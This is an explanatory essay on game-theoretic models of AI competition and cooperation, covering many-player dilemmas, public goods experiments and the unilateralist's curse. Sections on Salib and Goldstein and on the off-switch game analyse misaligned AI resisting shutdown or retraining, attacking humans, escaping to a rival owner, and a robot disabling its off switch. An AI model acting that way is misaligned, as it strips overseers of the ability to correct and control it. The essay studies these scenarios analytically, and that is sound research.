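Two-player models also work if an actor's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs with each partner and it can choose a different action for each. Suppose country A faces a prisoner's dilemma with country B (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 2, *S* = 1) and a stag hunt with country C (the same payoffs except *R* = 4.5), while B and C do not interact. B defects whatever A does. If A can choose separately, it gets 2 from mutual defection with B and 4.5 from mutual cooperation with C, a total of 6.5. If A must choose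 one action for both, it gets 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 by cooperating and 2 + 4 = 6 by defecting, as long as C cooperates. A therefore defects, C responds by defecting too, and A ends up with 4.

Tariffs and controls on chip exports can meet this condition, because a country can set them differently for each partner. The pace of AI development does not meet it, because the United States cannot be cautious towards China and reckless towards everyone else. Similarly, a company can share safety research with one rival and not another, but it cannot train its models at a different pace for each rival.

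The remaining condition is that the other actors are numerous, alike and individually too small to matter, so that each can take the rest as given. A wheat farmer treats the market price this way. If there were a thousand equal developers, one developer's restraint would slow the average by at most a thousandth, and nobody would react to it. The other developers, taken as a group, would not act strategically. The group could not make a promise or retaliate, so results about trust and tit-for-tat would not apply to it. The United States and China are much too large to meet this condition, and so are the few developers at the frontier, which watch one another closely. It may fairly describe the position of a small start-up, which can do little about the pace the leaders set.

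### Humanity and AI as the two players

Some writers go further and treat humanity as one player and AI as the other. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, do this to ask whether legal rights for AI systems would make people safer. They consider AGI systems that are partly misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what people want. The systems are also moderately powerful, so they might win a conflict with humanity but would not be certain to.

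Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that built it. The company would profit by replacing it with one that better serves the company's goals. Being shut down or retrained would stop the system from pursuing its own goals, so it has reason to resist. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs, with humanity's first.

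| | AIs ignore humans | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AIs | 3000, 3000 | 0, 5000 |
| Humans attack | 5000, 0 | 1000, 1000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the game as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is harder to solve than a stag hunt or chicken. They accept that the real game might be one of those instead.

One possible solution is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still exploit the systems, but would have to treat them somewhat better. If the protections shift a payoff of 1,500 from humans to AIs, an exploited AI gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But the solution is fragile. If exploiting AIs that don't fight back were originally worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, any shift large enough to satisfy the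 AIs would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the protections later, so AIs would have little reason to trust humans to keep them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary sales, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Without enforcement, each sale is a prisoner's dilemma in which honest trade earns each side 3, while a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating earns only 2, so both sides keep their word. They can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful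 surprise attack.

The result is a stag hunt, since mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein argue that payoff dominance and risk dominance both favour trade, but trade is risk-dominant only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds. After 1,667 rounds, trade is worth 5,001, and a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will. When trade is worth 9,000, 20% confidence is enough.

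Impatience is a bigger problem, because extra rounds cannot always make up for it. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later payoffs less weight, and write that adding it would generally just mean that cooperation needs more rounds. But if each round is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series of rounds with a payoff of 3 each is worth only 3/0.01 = 300. With their payoffs, trade can beat a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. The numbers are illustrative, and more valuable trades could beat an attack at a higher discount.

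The argument also depends on people having something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein point out that they can, even if AIs are better at every task. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its scarce chips for mathematics. This works if chips limit what the AI can do. If energy is the limit, people and the AI compete for the same resource, and the AI may do better by taking people's energy than by trading with them.

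### Many humans and many AI systems

Salib and Goldstein defend treating humanity as one player on the grounds that the law coordinates the behaviour of millions of people. Salib told Filan that the law lets an owner's payoffs determine, to a first approximation, what all humans do. If the owner wants a system shut down, the police and courts will help. This partly supports the claim that humanity can bind its members, but it also means that the payoffs in the table are largely the owner's. Salib and Goldstein observe that the company keeps the benefits of a shutdown while most of the risk of retaliation falls on others. People with no stake in the company might well prefer to leave the system alone, in which case humanity as a whole might not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

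The owner's interests also differ from everyone else's over granting AIs rights. Contract rights might enrich people in general, but the developer would lose control of a valuable product. Salib acknowledged to Filan that developers might respond by not building such systems or moving to another jurisdiction. He suggested that an AI could owe its creators a share of its revenue up to a cap, much as OpenAI once capped its investors' returns.

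National law cannot bind other countries, so a country may still attack an AI that has rights in another. Suppose ten independent authorities could each destroy the AI, and each has a 95% chance of leaving it in peace. The chance that all ten do so is about 60%. That is enough for the AI to prefer trade if trade is worth 6,000, which requires 50% confidence, but not if it is worth 5,500, which requires 67%.

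Salib and Goldstein offer a different defence of treating AI systems as one player. They argue that copies of one system are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. The first AGI might also crowd out investment in others, so treating AI as one player "may not be a simplification at all". The argument about copies is sound, but identical code does not guarantee identical goals. Two copies that each want to discover primes themselves are competitors, even though they would share a goal if they only wanted primes to be discovered. The investment argument fits less well with the race they describe, in which several companies are pursuing AGI at once. Salib told Filan that he and Goldstein were still working on how to define an AI agent's identity, possibly with tools from corporate law.

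If the AI systems are separate players, they can make separate deals. Salib and Goldstein mention that a system might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or some freedom. Such a deal would benefit the competitor and the AI but harm the owner, and the two-player table has no cell for it.

Separate AI systems might also want protection from one another. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that with many AIs, legal security for each would prevent any one of them from trying to dominate the rest. This overstates what the law can do, since it can restrain the most powerful system only if others are able and willing to enforce it. Still, the prospect of protection gives separate AI systems a reason to support a legal order, and they would not have this reason if they were all one player.

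The contracts are two-player games. A person can trade with one AI and refuse another, and the gains from each trade add up. The danger of war can't be split into separate trades in this way. Filan asked what would happen if an AI used the computing power it bought to get better at fighting, and Salib replied that people should be "medium worried". If humanity were one player, it would weigh that danger against the gains from the sale. An individual seller keeps the whole gain but bears only a small part of the danger, so people may sell things that humanity as one player would keep. Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties for AIs to limit such risks, including bans on buying weapons and on improving themselves without human oversight. Someone would have to enforce these duties in every country where the systems can trade.

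### The off-switch game with more than one person

Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would outlaw the off switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that a suitable shutdown protocol would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses an older two-player model to examine why a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

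Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −4 to a human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 3 on average, because the human allows the action when it is worth 6 and stops it otherwise. The robot therefore does not disable its off switch. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 6, it would gain nothing by letting the human decide.

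The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In this example, the robot does better by acting without permission once the human errs more than 40% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Adding a second person can undo the result even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose an action is worth 8 to Ann and −2 to Ben, and the robot is designed to maximise their total. Ben controls the off switch. If the robot asks before acting, Ben will turn it off and the total will be 0. If it acts without asking, the total will be 6. The robot now has a reason to disable the switch, because Ben decides based on his own payoff rather than the total.

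The robot may also have trouble finding out what people want. If Ben can persuade it that he would lose 10, the total appears to be −2, and the robot will switch itself off. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a robot that serves any number of people with different payoffs. It warns that impossibility theorems about voting apply here, so people may act strategically and make their preferences harder to learn. In one version of the game, people first show what they want by choosing among options that benefit them directly, and the robot then maximises the total payoff. To mislead the robot, people now have to choose options that are worse for them during the demonstration. Ben will do this to save himself 2 later if he has to give up only 1, but not if he has to give up 3.

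One obstacle is Gibbard's theorem, which implies that a collective decision procedure must give one person all the power, allow only two outcomes, or sometimes reward strategic behaviour. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) gets around it in this setting with a sufficiently "collegial" way of inferring preferences. Their mechanism has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, yet honesty is each person's dominant strategy. The mechanism still assumes that everyone shares one robot that maximises their total payoff.

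Rival developers or states would more likely have separate systems, each acting for its own principal (the person or organisation it serves). *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) gives an example in which two principals each choose action A, B or C after receiving a report from their own agent. Each principal can use only decision rules that give its agent no reason to lie. If principal 2 always chooses C, principal 1 does best by choosing A or B according to the report. Principal 2 then does best by following the reports too. But if there is any chance that principal 2 will choose A or B, principal 1 does best by always choosing C, and principal 2 then goes back to always choosing C.

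Both principals have consistent preferences, yet no pair of rules is stable. The economist Roger Myerson proved in 1982 that a weaker kind of solution, a quasi-equilibrium, always exists when there are finitely many possible decisions and types of agent. In this example's quasi-equilibrium, principal 1 could gain by changing its rule but does not, because even the slightest chance of principal 2 choosing A or B would give principal 1's agent a reason to lie.

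## The prisoner's dilemma with many players

If each developer is a separate player, one developer's restraint can benefit many others. Suppose restraint costs a developer 2.5 in lost revenue but makes a disaster less likely, which leaves every developer, including the one that restrains, better off by 1. With ten developers, a developer's payoff depends on how many of the other nine restrain.

| Others restraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
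|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for restraining | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Payoff for accelerating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. Whatever the others do, a developer gets 1.5 more by accelerating than by holding back, so accelerating is the dominant strategy. Yet each developer gets 7.5 if all of them hold back and 0 if all of them accelerate. A developer who accelerates alone gets 9.

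With only two developers and the same cost and benefit, mutual restraint gives each of them 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, while mutual acceleration gives them 0. Both therefore prefer mutual acceleration, and there is no dilemma. Anyone who modelled the ten developers as two, without changing the numbers, would conclude that an agreement to restrain would hurt both signatories. The dilemma first appears with three developers, when universal restraint gives each of them 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.

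### Schelling's definition

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that the two-player definition becomes ambiguous in larger groups, because "the other player" no longer means "all the others". Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, proposed four conditions for a prisoner's dilemma with many players:

1. All players have the same two options and the same payoffs.
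2. The same option is dominant for every player.
3. Whatever a player does, it is better off the more of the others choose the dominated option (restraint, in the example).
4. There is a number *k*, greater than 1, such that players who choose the dominated option do better than if nobody had chosen it, provided there are at least *k* of them. If there are fewer, they do not.

The smallest worthwhile group has *k* members. In the example *k* is 3, since three restrainers get 0.5 each while two would get −0.5. The three still have reason to envy the accelerators, who get 3 without giving anything up, and whether such a group would hold together is a separate question. In general, if restraining takes *c* from a player's own payoff and adds *b* to the payoff of each of the *n* players, including their own, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is greater than *b* but less than *nb*, and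 *k* is the first whole number above *c*/*b*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a simpler extension, in which every cooperator gets the sucker's payoff if even one player defects, so *k* equals the number of players. According to the encyclopedia, probably few real situations are like this.

Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, proved that the outcome in which everyone contributes and everyone benefits would beat any other attainable outcome in a vote among the players. In the ten-developer example, all ten prefer universal restraint to any outcome with seven or fewer restrainers. If eight restrain, the two accelerators get 8 each and would vote to keep that outcome, but they would lose eight to two. A single accelerator would lose nine to one. The developers would therefore vote for a rule that binds them all, even though none of them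 would restrain alone. Schelling's article opens with ice hockey players in the same position. One told *Newsweek* that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, but that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

### Schelling diagrams

Schelling graphed these games as two lines, one for a cooperator's payoff and one for a defector's, with the number of other players who cooperate on the horizontal axis. In the developer example, both lines rise by 1 with each additional restrainer, and the accelerator's line is 1.5 higher throughout.

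In any prisoner's dilemma that meets Schelling's conditions, the defector's line is always higher than the cooperator's, because defecting is dominant. Neither line ever falls, because cooperation by others never hurts. The right end of the cooperator's line is higher than the left end of the defector's line, because universal cooperation is better than none. *k* is determined by where the cooperator's line rises above the left end of the defector's line. In the example this happens between one and two other restrainers, so a restrainer needs at least two others to do better than if no one restrained.

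The gap between the lines is the temptation to defect, and it can change with the number of cooperators. If most whalers limit their catch, more whales are left for a whaler who does not, so the temptation grows as more whalers join the agreement. If members share the cost of a lighthouse, each new member makes joining cheaper, so the temptation shrinks. Restraint in AI development could resemble whaling, because one developer that speeds up while nine rivals stay cautious might capture the whole market, or it could resemble the lighthouse, because developers could split the cost of safety research.

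Schelling added a dotted line for the average payoff. In the developer example, each restrainer gives up 2.5 and adds 10 to the group's total, so the average is highest when everyone restrains. If only the first six restrainers bring everyone 1 each and any later ones bring 0.2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a seventh restrainer would add only 2 to the total while giving up 2.5. The total is 45 when six restrain and 43 when all ten do. With six restraining, the four accelerators would get 6 each and the restrainers 3.5 each, which is less than the 4.3 they would get if everyone restrained. The group would have to decide who is exempt, and perhaps take turns or compensate the restrainers. Some definitions exclude such cases. Molander's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, requires every additional cooperator to raise the total.

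### What changes when players join or merge

As long as each restrainer still brings everyone a benefit of 1, *k* is 3 however many developers there are. In other situations, *k* can rise as more actors join. In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and shipowners can join a scheme whose members each operate a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 members are enough, because they account for 30 ships at a time and the other owners for 10. With 120 owners, all 120 have to join, so 20 more owners raise *k* by 30. For AI, the effect of new developers on *k* depends largely on whether each cautious developer removes some danger regardless of what the rest do, or whether the danger arises once a certain number of developers race. In the second case, every new developer that races makes a worthwhile agreement harder to reach.

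Merging players can change the game. Suppose the ten developers in the first example form two blocs of five, and each bloc decides for all its members.

| | Bloc 2 restrains | Bloc 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 restrains | 7.5, 7.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Bloc 1 accelerates | 5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

Restraint is now dominant, because when a bloc restrains, each of its members gives up 2.5 and gets back 5. Schelling showed that when the lines have other shapes, two equal blocs may instead face a stag hunt, chicken or another prisoner's dilemma. So even if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, two governments with full control over them would not necessarily be in one.

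### One two-player table, two different games

In a second example, a developer gives up 1 by showing restraint. Every developer gains 0.7 if one shows restraint and 1.4 if two do. The payoffs for two developers are as follows.

| | Column restrains | Column accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Row restrains | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| Row accelerates | 0.7, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't specify how much a third restrainer would add. With ten developers, the benefit might keep growing by 0.7 for each restrainer, or it might stay at 1.4 until all ten restrain and then jump to 7. The jump could occur if a safety standard were of little use until everyone adopted it.

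| Others restraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady benefit: restrain | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Steady benefit: accelerate | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Late jump: restrain | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Late jump: accelerate | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With the steady benefit, accelerating always raises a developer's payoff by 0.3, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With the late jump, a developer that accelerates while all the others show restraint lowers its own payoff from 6 to 1.4. Universal restraint is therefore an equilibrium, and so is universal acceleration, which makes the game a stag hunt with many players. An agreement would need outside enforcement in the first game but not in the second.

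The two-player table does not distinguish the two games, because they differ only when there are three or more restrainers. Neither *k* nor the payoff from universal restraint distinguishes them, since *k* is 2 and the payoff is 6 in both games.

### How many games there are

Two players with two actions each can reach four outcomes. A player who is never indifferent can rank four outcomes in 4! = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Many of these are the same game with the rows, the columns or the players relabelled. Counting each game once leaves 78, few enough to list and study one by one. Twelve of them are symmetric, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, and appear four times each among the 576 pairs. The other 66 appear eight times each.

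Three players with two actions each can reach eight outcomes. Each player can rank them in 8! = 40,320 ways, which gives about 65.5 trillion combinations of rankings. There are 48 ways to relabel the players and their actions, so more than 1.3 trillion distinct games remain.

Modellers reduce this number by assuming, as Schelling did, that all players are alike and that only the number of cooperators matters. That leaves 12 games for two players and 360 for three. For ten players there are still more than a quintillion (a one followed by 18 zeros), because each player has 20 payoffs to rank, one for each combination of an action and a number of other cooperators. Most of these games describe nothing of interest, but a modeller who goes from two players to ten still has to make many choices that the two-player game does not determine. As the late jump shows, a single one of these choices can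 turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Do larger groups cooperate less?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups struggle to provide shared benefits because each member gets little from its own contribution. Hardin showed that, under Olson's assumptions, all but the smallest groups face a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Olson's argument works best when a fixed benefit is split among more people. Suppose restraint lowers a developer's own payoff by 2.5 and produces a total benefit of 10, shared equally among all developers. With three developers, each gets 3.3 from its own restraint, so restraint is dominant. With ten, each gets 1, and the game is the prisoner's dilemma from the first example. With a hundred, each gets 0.1, and *k* rises from 3 to 26. But if each developer's restraint gives every developer a benefit of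 1 regardless of group size, *k* stays at 3 and a larger group has more to gain from cooperating. A fair test of Olson's claim therefore has to separate the size of the group from each person's return on a contribution.

In each round of a public goods experiment, participants divide tokens between a private account and a group account. With a return of 0.30, a participant earns 1 cent for each token kept, while each contributed token pays 0.3 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy whenever the return is below 1, but the group as a whole earns more from contributions when the return multiplied by the number of members is above 1. Under these conditions, game theory predicts no contributions in small and large groups alike, so any effect of group size has to come from people who depart from that prediction.

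*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 with returns of 0.30 and 0.75. People contributed more when the return was higher. At the same return, groups of 10 contributed no less than groups of 4, and if anything slightly more. Larger groups did worse only when their members also got a lower return.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the design to groups of 40 and 100, because ten people may not count as a large group. Its 87 experiments involved 1,908 students, who received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30, but size made no clear difference at 0.75. Groups of 40 with a return of only 0.03 started lower and soon contributed very little.

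The smallest worthwhile group helps make sense of this pattern. At a return of 0.30, four contributors are enough to do better than if nobody contributed. That is everyone in a group of 4, but only 4% of a group of 100. At a return of 0.03, a group of 40 needs 34 contributors. Contributions were low in both cases where all or nearly all members had to contribute.

However, most of these students had less to lose by contributing in large groups. In 77 of the 87 experiments, they earned up to three points of course credit, scaled to the gap between the lowest and highest earnings possible in their group. This gap is much wider in a large group, so at a return of 0.30, contributing every token lowered a student's credit by about 1.3 points in a group of 4 but only 0.07 points in a group of 100. Isaac and colleagues also ran three experiments with groups of 40 for cash, at the same return, and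 these groups contributed even more than those that played for credit. The scaling therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but there were only three cash groups, and one of them consisted of people who had been in the other two.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, avoided this problem by paying everyone in cash. They linked four German laboratories online and tested 5,160 people in groups of 8 to 100. At a return of 0.02, people in groups of 60 contributed an average of 11.1% of what they had, and people in groups of 100 contributed 13.4%. At a return of 0.04, the averages were 20.2% and 22.8%. Doubling the return thus raised contributions much more than the larger group size, which raised them only a little.

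Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson's hypothesis fails, partly because groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 per member contributed about as much as groups of 8 with a return of 0.25. But each cent contributed returned a total of 4 cents to the large groups and only 2 to the small ones. Holding that total constant, as several of their experiments happen to do, is a better test of Olson's argument about shrinking shares.

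| Total value of a contributed cent | Average contributions, by group size |
|---|---|
| 1.2 cents | 12.0% (20 people), 10.3% (30), 11.1% (60) |
| 2 cents | 26.9% (8 people), 13.4% (100) |
| 2.4 cents | 19.0% (40 people), 20.2% (60) |
| 3.6 cents | 25.6% (30 people), 26.0% (60) |

Groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8 when the total was the same, as Olson would expect. Between 20 and 60 people, size made hardly any difference. This is evidence against the idea that cooperation vanishes in large groups, but it does not rule out a drop between very small groups and larger ones. There are currently closer to 8 frontier developers than 60, so such a drop may matter more for AI than the results for large groups.

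Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when it is obvious that everyone gains from cooperation. As a proxy for how obvious this is, they use the difference between the actual return and the return at which cooperation breaks even (1 divided by the size of the group). The difference is 0.01 both for 20 people with a return of 0.06 and for 100 people with a return of 0.02, and contributions were similar, at 12.0% and 13.4%. This measure fitted average contributions better than the share of the group that must cooperate for the cooperators to gain, although that share did better in some analyses of the first round. *Conditional cooperation and group size* describes findings on the effect of group size, all else equal, as mixed.

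Contributions usually fall as the game goes on, whatever the size of the group. In the German groups of 60 and 100 with returns of 0.02 and 0.04, they started at 26% to 39% and ended at 3% to 8%. The length of the game also matters. When Isaac and colleagues ran 40 rounds with experienced groups of 10, contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%. In one group that played 60 rounds, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. After ten rounds, the 40-round and 60-round groups were contributing more than groups whose game ended there. People seem to have kept contributing while enough rounds were left for others to respond. If they had only been learning that keeping their tokens earns them more, they would have stopped contributing at about the same point in all of these games.

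## When the outcome depends on total effort, the least careful actor or a single actor

In the public goods experiments, each contributed token was worth the same to the group, whoever gave it. Many shared benefits do not add up this way. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how individual contributions produce a shared benefit. In a total-effort game, which he called summation, the contributions add up. In a weakest-link game only the lowest contribution counts, and in a best-shot game only the highest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrated the rules with a city's defences, which may depend on the combined work of everyone building a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

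If three developers put 1, 3 and 5 units of effort into safety, the total is 9, the lowest is 1 and the highest is 5. An extra unit from the developer contributing 3 raises the total to 10 but changes neither the lowest nor the highest, so it helps only when the outcome depends on total effort.

### Which AI risks follow which rule

Accumulated harm resembles a total-effort game. If AI-generated falsehoods gradually make people distrust everything they read, each developer that filters its system's output reduces the problem a little. A careless release is closer to a weakest-link game. Once one developer has published a model that can help amateurs make a pathogen, the other developers' caution does not undo the release. Research on a safety method that everyone can use is closer to a best-shot game, because one developer can find the method and publish it.

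Each of these classifications can be disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, in which case the least careful actor would determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count overstates the problem if only a few programmes can afford the necessary computing power. And if careful developers can use their own systems to detect and contain a dangerous one, the outcome depends more on total effort. The classification may also change over time. A single success is enough to find a safety method, but if using it slows developers down, the benefit depends on how many adopt it, or on whether all of them do. Varian notes that many systems combine these cases.

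### How the rules affect free riding

Varian's model shows why the classification matters. Suppose every developer values avoiding a disaster at 100, and the chance of avoiding it is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the effort that counts under the given rule. The marginal value of effort to each developer is then 100/(1 + *x*)² per unit. If a unit of effort costs 1 for developer A, 4 for B and 25 for C, then A would stop at 9 units if it were alone (a 90% chance of avoiding disaster), B at 4 (80%) and C at 1 (50%).

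In a total-effort game, A provides all 9 units and the others provide none, because any further effort would cost them more than it is worth to them. In a weakest-link game, nobody gains by doing more than C, so they can expect at most a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. Adding C therefore makes no difference to A and B in a total-effort game, but lowers their chance from 80% to 50% in a weakest-link game. A fourth developer with a unit cost of 0.25 would raise the chance to 95% in a total-effort game and leave it unchanged in a weakest-link game. Varian finds more generally that when actors' costs differ, adding actors makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

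With ten identical developers whose unit cost is 1, the games differ in how far the developers fall short of what would be best for the group. In the total-effort game, they still stop at a combined 9 units, although the group would gain by continuing to about 31 units, or a 97% chance. In the weakest-link game, 9 units each is both an equilibrium and the best result for the group. But any lower common level is also an equilibrium, since no developer gains by being more careful than the rest. The obstacle is trust, as in the stag hunt, and experimenters study it with minimum-effort games.

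Hirshleifer likewise concluded that free riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in the laboratory. But their players took turns, which Varian shows removes the trust problem from a weakest-link game, as it does from a stag hunt. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about developers who cannot see what the others are doing.

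The rule also affects which laws work. In a total-effort game, a court can make the actor with the lowest costs pay for everyone's losses. This fails in a weakest-link game, where everyone must be careful, because an actor that expects full compensation has no reason to be. Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, which makes an actor pay only if its care fell below a set standard.

### The volunteer's dilemma

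In the best-shot game, as in the total-effort game, Varian expects the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs to do all the work. But if two developers are nearly alike, either could be the only contributor, and each would prefer that the other do it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) reduces this problem to a single choice. Each of *n* players can volunteer at a cost *c*, which gives every player, including the volunteer, a benefit *b*. One volunteer is enough, and if nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0.

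For example, several developers might notice the same flaw in a training method they all use. A fix is worth 4 to each of them, but publishing it reduces the publisher's payoff by 1 because it takes staff time and gives up secrecy. With two developers, this is almost chicken, with *T* at 4, *R* and *S* both at 3, and *P* at 0. Neither action is dominant, and any outcome in which exactly one developer publishes is an equilibrium. If the developers cannot agree on who should publish, they may end up randomising.

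Let *q* be the probability that a developer stays silent. Volunteering yields *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent yields *b* unless the other *n* − 1 developers are silent too, so its average payoff is *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). A developer is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The probability that all *n* stay silent is then

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

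With *c*/*b* at one quarter, two developers each volunteer 75% of the time, and nobody acts in about 6% of cases. Ten developers each volunteer 14% of the time, and nobody acts in 21% of cases. The chance that nobody acts approaches 25% as the group grows.

*Let George Do It* points out that one person's sacrifice can benefit a group of any size, yet a larger group may be less likely to get it. Olson's pessimism about large groups is therefore justified here, even though nobody's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In experiments, people volunteer less often in larger groups, but more often than this equilibrium predicts.

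Randomising is also wasteful. Each developer averages 3, the same as if it had simply volunteered, so it gains nothing from having nine others who might do the job. If the developers appoint one volunteer, that developer gets 3 and the rest get 4. The appointment needs no enforcement, because a volunteer who backed out would get 0. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* argues that many conflicts that researchers model as many-player prisoner's dilemmas are really volunteer's dilemmas. Where that is true, assigning the job may achieve more than threatening those who do nothing.

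### The unilateralist's curse

When any one actor can carry out a harmful act, the danger is that someone will, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is that nobody acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that someone may do so even if every actor wants what is best for all. If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful act as good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 5%, that is about 10% for two actors and 40% for ten.

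The actors in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are correct on average. But the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the highest of ten estimates tends to be further from the truth than the highest of two. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits eventually destroyed large areas of farmland. In AI, an obvious candidate for this problem is publishing the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone run it. A similar problem arises with vetoes. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, the treaty fails 40% of the time.

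Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. The actors can start by sharing their evidence, but they may still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the risky act. Without communicating, an actor can consider what it would mean if its estimate were the highest. In one of their examples, a lone actor should go ahead if it values the act at more than 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four.

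Actors can also keep their opinions but leave the decision to the law, a vote or one chosen member. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on guidelines. If ten actors vote and each independently errs 5% of the time, a majority will approve a harmful act in only about three cases in a million. But a vote among those who can build a technology may leave out actors who never learned to build it because they had decided it was harmful. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this bias.

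The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that rational actors would not simply follow their own judgement. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others act whenever they think the act is good, their inaction is evidence against it. But if everyone held back for this reason, inaction would no longer be evidence, and each actor would again have reason to trust its own judgement. In the symmetric equilibrium, actors who think the act is good therefore go ahead only some of the time.

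In the post's model, suppose an act is as likely to be good as bad, each actor judges it correctly 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If the act is bad and nine actors follow their own judgement, at least one goes ahead 92% of the time. If they follow the equilibrium strategy, this happens 43% of the time, about the same as for two actors. This more cautious strategy thus stops the risk from growing as actors are added, but a majority vote among the nine would cut it to 5%.

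All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is often false. Actors read the same research, talk to one another and may share blind spots. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that real actors probably have overlapping information. Shared errors weaken both the curse and its best remedy, the vote. If each actor's error rate stays at 5%, but all ten make the same mistake together in 4% of cases and the remaining errors are independent, the chance that somebody acts falls from 40% to about 14%. However, the vote now fails at least 4% of the time, because everyone is wrong at once.

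Asking several AI systems for advice may not restore independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

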